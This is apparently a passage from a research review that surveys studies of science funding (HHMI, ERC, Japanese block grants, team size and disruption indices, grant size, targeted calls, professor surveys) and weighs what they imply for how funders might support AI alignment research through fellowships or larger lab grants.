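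Veugelers and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by the journals in its reference list. A paper was novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and more novel if the two journals had little in common. About 14% of applicants had published at least one paper in the top 1% for novelty in its field and year during the five years before they applied. Such papers are a reasonable proxy for risk because they are more likely than others both to be highly cited and to be ignored.

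Among ERC applicants with similar citation records, those with highly novel papers were less likely to win grants. This penalty is hard to see in the raw figures because applicants with highly novel papers were also more likely to have highly cited ones, which the panels strongly favoured. Applicants with a highly cited paper and no highly novel one had the best chances. Those with a highly novel paper and no highly cited one had the worst, below even applicants with neither.

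The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The 2025 journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. One reason may be that each panel had to review 100 to 200 applications in the first round and probably relied on citation counts and journal names. Novel papers take longer to attract citations and tend to appear in less prestigious journals, so young scientists may not yet have received much recognition for them. The panels also tried to reach consensus, which is difficult when some experts love a proposal and others dislike it.

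The same pattern appears outside the ERC. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science*, found that novel scientists were more likely than others to apply to a leading Swiss funding programme, but received lower ratings and were less likely to win. These results fit Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument that funders who make long commitments choose recipients more carefully.

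To measure the effect of the funding, Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants' papers in the five years before and after they applied. Senior winners' chances of publishing highly novel work did not rise relative to those of unsuccessful applicants. Early-career winners' chances did rise relative to those of early-career applicants who lost in the final round. The study found no sign in either group that the grant increased the chance of publishing a highly cited paper. Much of ERC grantees' success may therefore come from how the ERC selects them.

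The early-career result partly reflects a change among the losing finalists, who cut back sharply on highly novel work, while winners produced slightly more of it than before. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty was not rewarded and were preparing for their next application. The grant seems to have protected young scientists from pressure to play safe more than it encouraged them to take new risks. If alignment researchers respond in the same way, a competition could make its winners' work a little more adventurous and the work of a larger number of losers more cautious.

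The effect is also rather fragile. It disappears if the cutoff for a novel paper is the top 5% instead of the top 1%, or if the measure is how unusual a pair of journals is instead of whether the pair is new. It appears in the physical sciences and engineering, where the ERC places computer science, but not in the life sciences.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the HHMI study, which found a large effect among biologists. The terms of the awards may explain some of the difference. HHMI investigators could expect a lenient first review and long-term support, while ERC winners had to compete again after five years. Five years may also be too short for a new line of research in biology to show results. Alternatively, the HHMI estimate may be too high.

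### Block funding in Japan

Japanese professors have traditionally received research money through both competitive project grants and block funding. The university passes block funding on to each professor's group without a competition, usually at about $15,000 to $35,000 a year. *Funding model and creativity in science*, by Wang, Lee and Walsh, used this arrangement to compare the two kinds of funding within one country.

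Wang and colleagues surveyed Japanese scientists about papers from 2001 to 2006, asking how much of the money for a particular project came from each source. About 27% replied, and the analysis covers 1,399 university and hospital professors. This is better than using the acknowledgements in papers, where scientists often thank all their funders and leave out block funding. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and measured novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of journals.

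Contrary to the study's hypothesis that competitive grants would produce more conventional work, competitively funded papers were more novel on average than block-funded ones, by 0.35 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2. The advantage was 0.60 points for senior researchers, but for assistant professors, competitively funded papers were about 0.34 points less novel. There was a similar reversal for women, although they led only 5% of the projects. The advantage was also larger at leading universities than at others, but that difference was not statistically significant.

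Wang and colleagues then tried to separate the choice of projects from the effect of the grant. They reasoned that if a project had gone as planned, the money had probably not changed its direction, so any difference in novelty must have come from which projects won funding. If the plan had changed, the difference could reflect both. The disadvantage for junior researchers was larger among projects that had changed, which suggests that grants made their work more conventional as well as going to their more conventional proposals. Junior researchers may have felt bound to deliver what they had promised. Wang and colleagues call the assumptions behind this test "perhaps heroic", and it relies on researchers' memories of their original plans, which are not very reliable.

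A small amount of block funding with no conditions seems to have suited junior researchers better than a competitive grant. This is relevant to alignment funders because most alignment fellows are junior and their research budgets are of a similar size. However, a fellowship is comparable to block funding only in the freedom it gives after the award. Applicants still have to compete for it, so they face pressure to propose something that reviewers will like.

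### From biology to alignment

The awards in these studies differ from alignment fellowships in important ways, as a comparison with the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship shows.

| | HHMI investigator | ERC starting grant | Japanese block funding | Future of Life Institute doctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Established head of a lab | Scientist 2 to 12 years after the PhD | A professor's group | Doctoral student |
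| Length | Renewable, with a median of about 16 years | Up to five years | Continuing | Five years |
| Money | About $1 million a year | Up to €1.5 million in total | About $15,000 to $35,000 a year | $40,000 a year, tuition and a $10,000 research fund |
| Staff | An existing lab | Enough to hire a team | The professor's group | None |

The researchers HHMI supported already ran labs, and so did the controls, so the study compares flexible, secure lab funding with lab funding tied to a project, not individuals with labs. An alignment funder convinced by it could just as well decide to give established groups long, flexible grants. The ERC results also come from people with money to hire a team. Of the three awards, Japanese block funding is the closest to a fellowship in size, and it produced more novel work only among some groups of researchers.

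Freedom might matter more to a doctoral student than to the head of a lab, because students have less of it to start with. But a supervisor's grants and interests may determine a student's topic whatever the fellowship allows. None of the studies covers doctoral students. In both the ERC and Japanese results, funding terms affect junior researchers more than senior ones, so they plausibly affect students too.

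The studies also do not measure the balance between theory and experiment. A biologist who moves from one protein to another publishes papers with new keywords but uses the same methods, and an alignment researcher could likewise change topics and still do experiments. The greater novelty of HHMI investigators' work is therefore no reason to expect fellows to write more theory.

These measurements would be difficult to repeat in alignment. The ERC and Japanese studies use pairs of journals, while alignment researchers publish much of their work at conferences or post it online. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) applied a related measure to tens of millions of papers in many fields but excluded conference proceedings. Alignment papers also lack the standard subject headings that medical databases attach to papers. Expert ratings like those in the Pioneer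 evaluation would be easier to adapt, although alignment experts disagree so much about which approaches are useful that the choice of raters could determine the result.

The cost of research differs too. NIH grants paid for laboratory work for both groups in the HHMI comparison, so everyone in it could run experiments, whereas an alignment fellow with $10,000 for research may not be able to afford them.

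### The delay before results

The HHMI investigators pulled ahead of the controls only after four to five years, which was how long their better papers took to appear. The economists then had to wait for other scientists to cite those papers. The economists followed people appointed in 1993 to 1995 until 2006. The Pioneers' papers also took longer to appear than those of the R01 holders, but gathered citations somewhat faster once published.

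Many alignment fellowships would end before a gap as large as HHMI's developed. A two-year postdoctoral fellowship would end before the gap started to open, and a five-year doctoral fellowship would end at about the time it did. HHMI investigators could keep working on the same problem for another decade. To get a similar result, an alignment funder would probably have to offer renewals or be confident that someone else would keep funding the work.

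The delay matters more in alignment because AI is changing quickly. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An award that starts in early 2027 and follows HHMI's timetable would begin to show its advantage in 2031 or 2032. If the forecast is right, AI systems could be doing most alignment research by then, and the decisions the research was meant to inform might already have been made.

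The forecast could also be wrong, so a funder has to weigh both possibilities. In the invented two-period example from the previous section, a safe topic yields 1 unit of research per period and a successful new topic yields 4. Now suppose there is only a chance s that research in the second period will still be useful. With secure funding, the new topic is worth trying if its chance of working is above

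1 / (4 + 3s)

This is about 14% if the second period is certain to count and 25% if it is certain not to. Like insecure funding, a short horizon therefore rules out long shots but leaves the more promising new topics worth trying.

That calculation assumes that a successful new topic produces results in the first period, but HHMI's delay suggests that results take longer. If a successful new topic produces nothing until the second period, its chance of working has to be above 1 / (3s), where s is the chance that the second period will count. This threshold is 33% when the second period is certain to count and 67% when there is an even chance that it will. If s is below a third, no new topic is worth starting, however promising it looks. More periods would make exploration more attractive only if the later ones were likely to count.

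So the delay matters most for fellows who start from scratch on topics that need years of preparation. It matters less for those who already have a promising but unfunded line of work, or whose research could produce something useful within a year. Biology experiments can also be slow in ways that alignment research is not, such as when animals must mature before they can be studied. AI tools may shorten alignment work further. The four to five years at HHMI therefore suggests that a long delay is possible in alignment, but it is not a good estimate of its length.

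A funder that wants to know whether its fellowships are working can't wait as long as the HHMI study took. It could check after a year or two whether fellows and rejected finalists have moved to questions they weren't working on when they applied. The comparison is important because many people find a way to pursue their ideas without the award, as the Pioneer applicants showed.

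## Studies of team size and concentrated funding

Other research on science funding examines whether many small teams or grants achieve more than a few large ones. These studies cover far more papers than the HHMI comparison, and most find an advantage for small teams or small grants. However, critics have undermined the best-known result, and the studies of grants tend to understate the cost of small awards.

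### Small and large teams

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams develop existing ones. In 2019, *Nature* published a version covering 65 million items.

They used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had devised. It sorts later papers into three groups:

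- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite it together with its references, and 110 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 30) / 200 = 0.15. Scores range from −1, when every later paper cites both the new paper and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new one. The reasoning is that if researchers stop citing the older work, the new paper has probably replaced it.

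Wu and colleagues ranked papers by disruption and found that the average rank fell by 70% as teams grew from one author to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for the topic. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to be cited.

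According to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans concluded that funders should act like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". But in their preprint, Wu and colleagues found that in 4.9 million papers from 2008 to 2012, small teams with money from large government funders were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, that applicants may expect this, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it submitted. If so, dividing a large grant into small project grants might not lead to more disruptive work.

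### Criticism of the disruption index

A paper's score depends heavily on how many references it has. Suppose the paper in the example had cited more of the existing literature. Ten of the 60 papers counted as citing only that paper would now be counted as also citing one of its references, and another 300 papers would be counted because they cite the added references alone. The score would fall to (50 − 40) / 500 = 0.02, although the research is the same. Larger teams cite more references, so their scores would be lower even if their work were equally original.

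Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that reference lists and teams have both grown over time. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, with six references, scores 0.96 on the index, while the 2001 human genome paper, with 452, scores slightly below zero. Ranking papers by score also exaggerates differences, because most scores are so close that a tiny change can move a paper many places. After adjusting for references and citations, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly with team size.

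Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this analysis counted only five years of citations, too short a period for small teams' work to gain recognition. When they reran the same model with longer citation periods, the small-team advantage returned at about ten years.

In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested how much such choices matter by running 320 versions of the analysis on about 108,000 papers. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 69% of the versions. They then kept only the 60 versions they considered sound, which compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citations and allowed at least ten years for citations to accumulate. Small teams were more disruptive in 58 of these, but the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5%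 of a standard deviation, compared with 30% between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally.

The latest analysis, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reverses the original finding that larger teams are less disruptive. Huang and Xie studied 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also devised a measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. This measure rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

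In tests on six collections of celebrated papers, such as Nobel Prize-winning work, the new measure ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one at least 94% of the time. The original index did so between 26% and 79% of the time. For papers that had won "test of time" awards in computer science, it ranked them correctly 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

However, the new measure may partly reflect popularity. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a new paper, 100 cite one of its references, and 50 cite both. The score against that reference is 0.86. If only 40 papers cite the new paper, 5% of them still cite the reference too, and the reference still has 100 citations, the score is 0.26. Celebrated papers attract many citations, and papers by large teams do too, to a lesser extent. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

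The claim that small teams are more disruptive therefore gives a funder little reason to prefer them. Team size is also a poor guide to the type of award, since a fellow may publish with ten co-authors and a member of a large institute may publish alone.

### Returns to larger grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, looked at money directly. They followed 374 Canadian researchers in three fields who held grants from the country's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, and compared each person's funding with their papers and citations over four years. They modelled the relationship as

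I = aF^b

where I is scientific impact, F is funding, and a and b are estimated from the data. If b is 1, doubling the funding doubles the impact. If b is below 1, there are diminishing returns, and two grants produce more in total than one grant twice the size. Their estimates imply that a researcher with twice the funding had this much more impact:

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
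|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Total citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |

Most of the figures are below 100%, but the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger for some measures than others. For total citations, none of the three estimates differs significantly from 100%. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

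Variation among researchers is an argument for smaller grants, because funding two people instead of one gives the funder two chances of finding somebody exceptional. Fortin and Currie calculated that the best paper from one well-funded researcher would receive 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from two researchers with half as much money each.

Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, reached a similar conclusion from 182,810 grants in biology and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. They searched the lead researchers' papers for emerging keywords, the 5% of medical subject headings whose use was growing fastest in a given year. They gave extra weight to keywords whose use grew at least tenfold over the next decade, such as "apoptosis" (a form of cell death), which was an emerging keyword in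 1991 and part of the subject of a Nobel Prize in 2002.

Researchers with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords. The total rose in proportion to spending for grants of up to 5 million yen (roughly $45,000) and more slowly above that. The number of highly successful keywords per researcher fell once grants exceeded 50 million yen. Ohniwa and colleagues recommend small grants for many researchers, including those without outstanding records.

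Both studies counted all of a researcher's papers, whoever paid for the work, which can make returns to funding appear to diminish. Suppose a researcher would publish four papers without a grant, and every $50,000 adds one. The researcher would publish five papers with a $50,000 grant and six with a $100,000 grant, so the smaller grant seems to produce far more per dollar, even though each $50,000 adds one paper in both cases. The Japanese study is also biased against large grants, as its authors acknowledge, because it left out papers by other people on the grant unless the lead researcher was also an author.

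One of Fortin and Currie's results avoids the first problem. Researchers whose funding increased between the first four years and the next four did not publish noticeably more. This suggests that extra money added little, at least for professors who already had a grant.

Grant sizes are also hard to compare because the researcher's salary may come from elsewhere. The Japanese grants did not cover the lead researcher's salary, and the Canadian ones paid for costs such as supplies, fieldwork and students. If a university pays a professor $100,000 a year, a $300,000 grant costs the funder ten times as much as a $30,000 grant, but the full cost of the work is only about three times as high. Most of a doctoral fellowship pays for tuition and living costs, so an alignment funder cannot expect fellows to cost as little as these small grants appear to.

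### Centres of excellence

Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, studied awards closer to a lab-scale grant. They examined about 11,200 papers from 57 Danish centres of excellence, most of them funded for ten years. The papers received about twice as many citations as the world average for their field and year, and 26% were among the 10% most cited.

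Average citations per paper rose with the size of the annual grant up to about €1.45 million and then fell. The share of papers in the top 10% did not depend on grant size. The peak is also a rather uncertain guide for funders, since only about a quarter of the annual grants were larger. It is a peak in impact per paper, so a centre with €2 million could have less impact per paper but more in total.

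The study has no comparison group, so the centres' success may mainly reflect the foundation's choice of leading scientists. Bloch and colleagues also summarise research by Ida and Fukuzawa, who did compare members of Japanese centres with other scientists in eight fields. The centres' citations rose relative to the comparison group in information sciences, life sciences and medical sciences, but fell in mathematics and physics. This is weak evidence that large centres might suit empirical alignment work better than theory, because it comes from a single programme and physics includes a great deal of experiment.

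### Work that needs scale

Diminishing returns may begin only once a group is large enough to do the work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* presents the case for concentrating funding, which is that some research needs a telescope, a particle accelerator, a supercomputer or a large database, and that scientists who share a centre can build on one another's results. Wu and colleagues accept that experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider require a single huge collaboration.

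Studies of ordinary research groups suggest a much lower minimum. Bloch and colleagues report that productivity generally improves until a group has about five to eight members, with no clear benefit from growing further. Fortin and Currie saw signs of a threshold at roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, below which extra funding made no difference, but their sample included too few researchers to confirm it.

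An alignment group that trains its own models may need more than either figure suggests, because it has to pay for processors and engineers to keep them running. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the entire research funds of 20 Future of Life Institute fellows would pay for one engineer for one year. A three-year, $5 million grant could pay for two engineers for all three years and leave $3.8 million for everything else. Engineers are also more useful if they stay, since they know how the code works and which experiments have already failed.

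A large grant does not guarantee that a lab will hire engineers or be able to keep them. Of the 37 scientific staff at an average Danish centre, about 26 were doctoral students or postdocs, who would normally leave within a few years. An alignment funder that wants permanent engineers may have to ask for them and offer more than three years of funding.

### Why citations fit alignment poorly

Much of the alignment work online consists of company or institute reports, preprints, and posts on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Citation databases cover these badly or not at all, and their coverage of conventional computer science can also be poor. Bloch and colleagues left out computer science centres because their database included too few conference papers, and Wu and colleagues found that the small-team pattern did not hold consistently in computing, possibly for the same reason.

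Missing references can also produce absurd disruption scores. If a theory paper cites only six forum posts, a database may record it as having no references. Its score will then be 1, the maximum, once another paper cites it. An experimental paper from a large lab, with 60 references to conference papers, will probably score close to zero. The difference would mainly reflect where each team's sources were published.

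Citations also accumulate slowly, and Lin and colleagues' ten-year minimum would rule out nearly all research on current language models. Citation counts miss some of the influence that alignment funders care about most. For example, a company might change how it trains its models after reading a report and never cite it.

Expert ratings, like those in the Pioneer Award evaluation, do not depend on citation databases. In *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) used reviewers' quality scores for 113,877 British journal articles. Funded research tended to score higher in every broad field, even after they adjusted for team size. They did not examine grant size, so their results cannot show whether concentrating the money helps. They also found that citations were a poor guide to quality in the humanities and most social sciences, which is a concern for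 alignment theory that draws on philosophy or economics.

### Moving money from an institute to individuals

In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed 92 papers on whether to concentrate funding. They wrote in Research Professional News that the results were "not clear-cut". The research gives funders reason to doubt that doubling a well-funded group's grant will double its output, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen if a funder took $1 million a year from an alignment institute and gave it to 20 fellows at $50,000 each.

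The studies compare groups that already had different amounts of money, whereas this funder needs to know what the institute would give up. The loss might be small if the institute dropped its least promising project, but losing a fifth of its budget could end most of its empirical work if it gave up the cluster that all its experiments used. The 20 fellows would also differ from the Canadian and Japanese grantees, who were mostly established researchers with university posts. Many of the fellows would be students who still needed supervision, perhaps from the institute's own staff.

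Fortin and Currie's argument about variation applies better to alignment research, because it depends less on how a field publishes its work. Twenty fellows give a funder many chances of an exceptional result, unless they all pursue versions of the same idea. An institute that let 20 researchers choose their own projects would have the same advantage, so a funder could also get more variety by changing the terms of the institute's grant.

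## How far money changes what academics study

The studies of grant size and length mostly measure how much researchers publish, how often others cite their work or how original it is. A funder that wants more alignment research also needs to know how many academics will change topic for money, how far they will move from their current research, and whether they will stay with the new topic.

### The price of a new topic

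NIH runs open competitions for almost any health research. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a particular subject, often one its staff think scientists are neglecting. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work.

Myers first scored how similar each call was to each scientist's past papers. The scores come from the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. For two documents a and b, it adds up the following over every topic they share:

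λ_a × λ_b / f

Here λ is how heavily a document uses the topic, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. A shared topic that appears in one document in 10,000 therefore adds 100 times as much as one that appears in one in 100.

The data cover 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Myers modelled the decision to apply using the similarity score, the money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. More money attracts more rivals, so a model that ignored them would underestimate how much money attracts scientists. Accounting for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by roughly 70% to 90%.

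Similarity to a call still mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Most applicants already worked close to the subject.

In the model, if one unit of similarity raises the chance of applying by σ and one unit of money raises it by φ, a scientist who is one unit less similar needs σ/φ more money to be equally likely to apply. In the 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%.

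One standard deviation is a fairly small change of topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a closely related next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project one standard deviation further away, about the average distance for an NIH application, would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in monkeys.

These estimates use expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A funder could therefore quadruple it by doubling both. Myers found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, and that they attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset their extra cost.

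The $1 million figure is probably too high for much of alignment. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 and may be useless for another topic. A machine learning researcher who studies hostile inputs can use the same processors and much of the same code to study backdoors, and a mathematician has hardly any equipment to replace. Both still have to learn a new literature and build a new reputation, which could be hard for someone moving into alignment from a distant field.

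### Whether researchers stay

In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) examined 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They compared the wording of each call with the later papers of winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants. But winners moved no further than unsuccessful applicants, and this was most striking among men and junior researchers.

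Mancuso and Broström had expected an effect from applying as well as from winning. Writing a proposal gives people new ideas and collaborators, and some unsuccessful applicants find other money or do a smaller version of the project. If so, a competition run by an alignment funder could draw many more people into the field than it funds. Another possible explanation is that the applicants were already moving towards the topic and would have reached it without the call for proposals.

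Most of the evidence suggests that targeted funding doesn't change what researchers study for long. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 British scientists, matching those who won grants on themes chosen by the funder with those who won grants for their own ideas. The first group changed topic more during the grant, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out. The Research on Research Institute likewise found no longer-term shift among scientists with targeted Swiss and Norwegian grants, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*.

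Myers says in his slides, without qualification, that the changes persist, but Mancuso and Broström cite the same study as showing that winners' papers resemble the call at first and less so a few years later. Both could be right if scientists return partway to their earlier topics. An alignment funder can more safely plan around the British result, because that study compares two groups of grant winners and follows them after the funding ends.

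### What professors say they would do with a grant

The studies of targeted calls do not show whether a grant's size or length matters more, because in practice larger grants also tend to be longer. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided this problem by using a survey. They emailed about 132,000 professors at some 150 leading American research institutions, and 4,175 research-active professors, in subjects from medicine to history, completed the survey.

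Myers and Tham asked each professor to imagine receiving an unexpected grant for any research they liked, with its size set at random between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make. The last two columns show the estimated effect, in percentage points, of doubling the grant's size or length.

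| Change | Share choosing it | Double the money | Double the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Work faster | 36% | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | −0.2 | +1.2 |

These effects are small. Only three remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons: both effects on speed, and the effect of money on expanding ongoing projects. Even increasing funding from $100,000 to $2 million makes professors only about 8 points more likely to expand their ongoing projects and about 5 points less likely to try something less related.

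It is still surprising that these professors, if anything, explored less as the grant grew, because economists have found that drug companies explore more after a cash windfall. Myers and Tham suggest that a new line of work may need something scarce, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a large sum is easier to spend on existing projects. The professors' spending plans are consistent with this, since those offered larger grants planned to spend a smaller share on other people's salaries. An alignment lab that cannot find suitable staff could also end up putting a large grant into its existing projects.

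Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling the length had an effect about 7 points larger for them than for professors without tenure, who may face a review of their own long before the grant ends. This fits the Howard Hughes study, whose investigators mostly had secure posts or were on their way to one. It is awkward for fellowships, since most of them go to doctoral students and postdocs, who have no permanent job. (The survey included no students or postdocs, so untenured professors are the closest group.)

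The professors described what they would do with hypothetical money, and only 3.3% of those contacted finished the survey. Myers and Tham corrected for the low response rate by randomly varying the incentives and reminders they sent, and the respondents had similar funding and publications to other professors. The answers also measure only priorities, so a professor who picks "riskier projects" over "work faster" may be planning to take only a very modest risk.

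### Who wants which grant

A second question asked the same professors to choose between two grants, one short and one long. They saw the size of the short one and had to say how large the long one would need to be to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant of A dollars over D years as proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ)

They estimated γ at about 0.77, which means that professors valued a 1% increase in a grant's money more than three times as much as a 1% increase in its length. The average professor with a $782,000 grant over three and a half years would give up only about $57,000 for another year.

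Professors differed in ways that matter for comparing fellowships with lab-scale grants. Those whose work needed more capital, or who could easily raise funds elsewhere, cared more about how much money a grant provided. More risk-averse professors cared more about how long it lasted. Myers and Tham combined these traits with age and reliance on grants for salary. They found that the fifth of professors who cared most about money would give up about $44,000 for an extra year of grant length, and the fifth who cared least would give up about $71,000.

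If alignment researchers have similar preferences, theorists will lean towards long, modest fellowships and experimenters towards large grants, so the two groups of winners would differ before either had spent any money. Long fellowships might also attract some of the more cautious researchers, which a funder hoping for bold work would not want. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners then do.

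### Prestige and speed

A fellowship also brings recognition, which can attract people to a topic even if they never receive any of the money. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied over 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, comparing those associated with a prize to similar topics without one. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers, gained 37% more new entrants and kept 55% more of the scientists already working on them.

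Research funding did not explain this growth, although the growth was stronger when the prize included money, rewarded recent work or belonged to a single discipline. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching on past growth cannot fully rule that out. A fellowship is also a weaker signal than a prize, because it rewards promise and often goes to a student few people have heard of. For an alignment funder, the closer parallel would be a prize for finished alignment research, which could encourage people already in the field and advertise the field to others.

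Because AI changes quickly, a funder might also want to award grants quickly. The US National Science Foundation offers rapid-response grants, called RAPID, for urgent work on emerging subjects. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, found that RAPID grants were significantly less novel than the foundation's ordinary grants, though papers from them attracted significantly more citations. The foundation's EAGER grants, meant for risky exploratory ideas, were not more novel than ordinary grants either.

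Zhuang and Acuna measured the novelty of about 170,000 grants using the grants' short public summaries. They used software to reduce the wording of the previous two years' grants to 50 topics and identify which mixtures of topics were common. New grants scored higher the further they were from those mixtures. To check the method, they replaced 4% of the earlier grants with near copies of a grant on gravitational waves, and that grant's score fell from 0.516 out of 1 to zero.

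The check shows that the software works as intended, but also that the score depends heavily on what else an agency has funded. An equally original alignment grant might have looked very novel when there were few others and conventional a few years later. Even with that limitation, the RAPID result makes sense, because a scientist who has to start within weeks will probably use methods and data they already have. Quick grants should therefore suit committed alignment researchers better than newcomers, who need time to read.

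### Relabelling existing work

Some alignment researchers suspect that academics relabel their existing work as AI safety to win money. Professors have an incentive to do this because the money can pay for students, and they can take the terms from funders' published topic lists. Critics add that very few professors would support a student who wanted to explore basic questions about alignment with no publishable result in sight. There has been a similar dispute over whether one multi-year fellowship is relevant to safety.

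Direct evidence is scarce because it requires comparing researchers' work before and after they adopted the label. Health research offers a rough parallel. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of EU- and NIH-funded projects with the resulting papers. Changes in funding policy clearly altered the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so would honest attempts at new work that proved too difficult. The study attributes the gap to constraints on how health research is done.

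The Swedish results are similarly ambiguous. Winners moved no closer to the call's topic than losers did, so they may have written the proposal the funder wanted and then carried on as before. But the losers also moved closer, with no grant to justify, which suggests that at least some of the interest was real. Thelwall and colleagues cite research suggesting that larger grants carry a different risk, that a group may opportunistically shift its whole programme towards available money. This would change what the group studies, though perhaps not permanently.

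Text analysis has trouble distinguishing a change in research from a change in how the research is described. If a researcher adds a paragraph on AI risk to the introduction of an otherwise unchanged paper, software that compares wording will record a move towards alignment. It would be better to compare the methods, the experiments and the claims the results are meant to support.

The main reply to the charge is that the same work can serve both ordinary engineering and safety. Robustness research is meant to make models behave acceptably when inputs are unusual or hostile. This helps companies build reliable products, and it also bears on whether a safety measure will hold up when someone tries to defeat it. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, can help engineers fix errors and might also reveal that a model is pursuing a goal nobody intended. A researcher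 who began such work for ordinary reasons and later noticed its relevance to safety hasn't misled anyone by saying so.

This reply makes a convincing case that the work is valuable, but a funder also has to ask whether it would have happened anyway. Suppose a funder gives ten useful projects $100,000 each, and six would have gone ahead on other money. The funder has paid $1 million for four additional projects, or $250,000 each. If the other six teams use their grants to do twice as much, the funder gets much more for its money. Funders have reason to check, because most of the NIH Pioneer applicants who were turned down went ahead with some of their plans anyway.

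### Newcomers and committed researchers

A funder trying to recruit newcomers will probably get the most from students, who have little past work to move away from. Myers's estimates apply to scientists with a publication record, and they imply that $5 million would cover the premium for one established scientist for five years. The same sum would pay for about 23 doctoral fellows at Open Philanthropy's costs. Even if half of them would have worked on alignment anyway, the funder would have recruited 11 or 12 people. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fellowships, because an established professor can start work sooner and may bring a research group along.

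The survey gives some support for starting with small grants to professors outside the field. A modest grant may be enough for them to try an alignment question, whereas a lab-scale grant is more likely to expand the lab's existing work, perhaps under a new label. That professors tend to drift back to their earlier work is a reason to have more money ready for those whose first attempt goes well.

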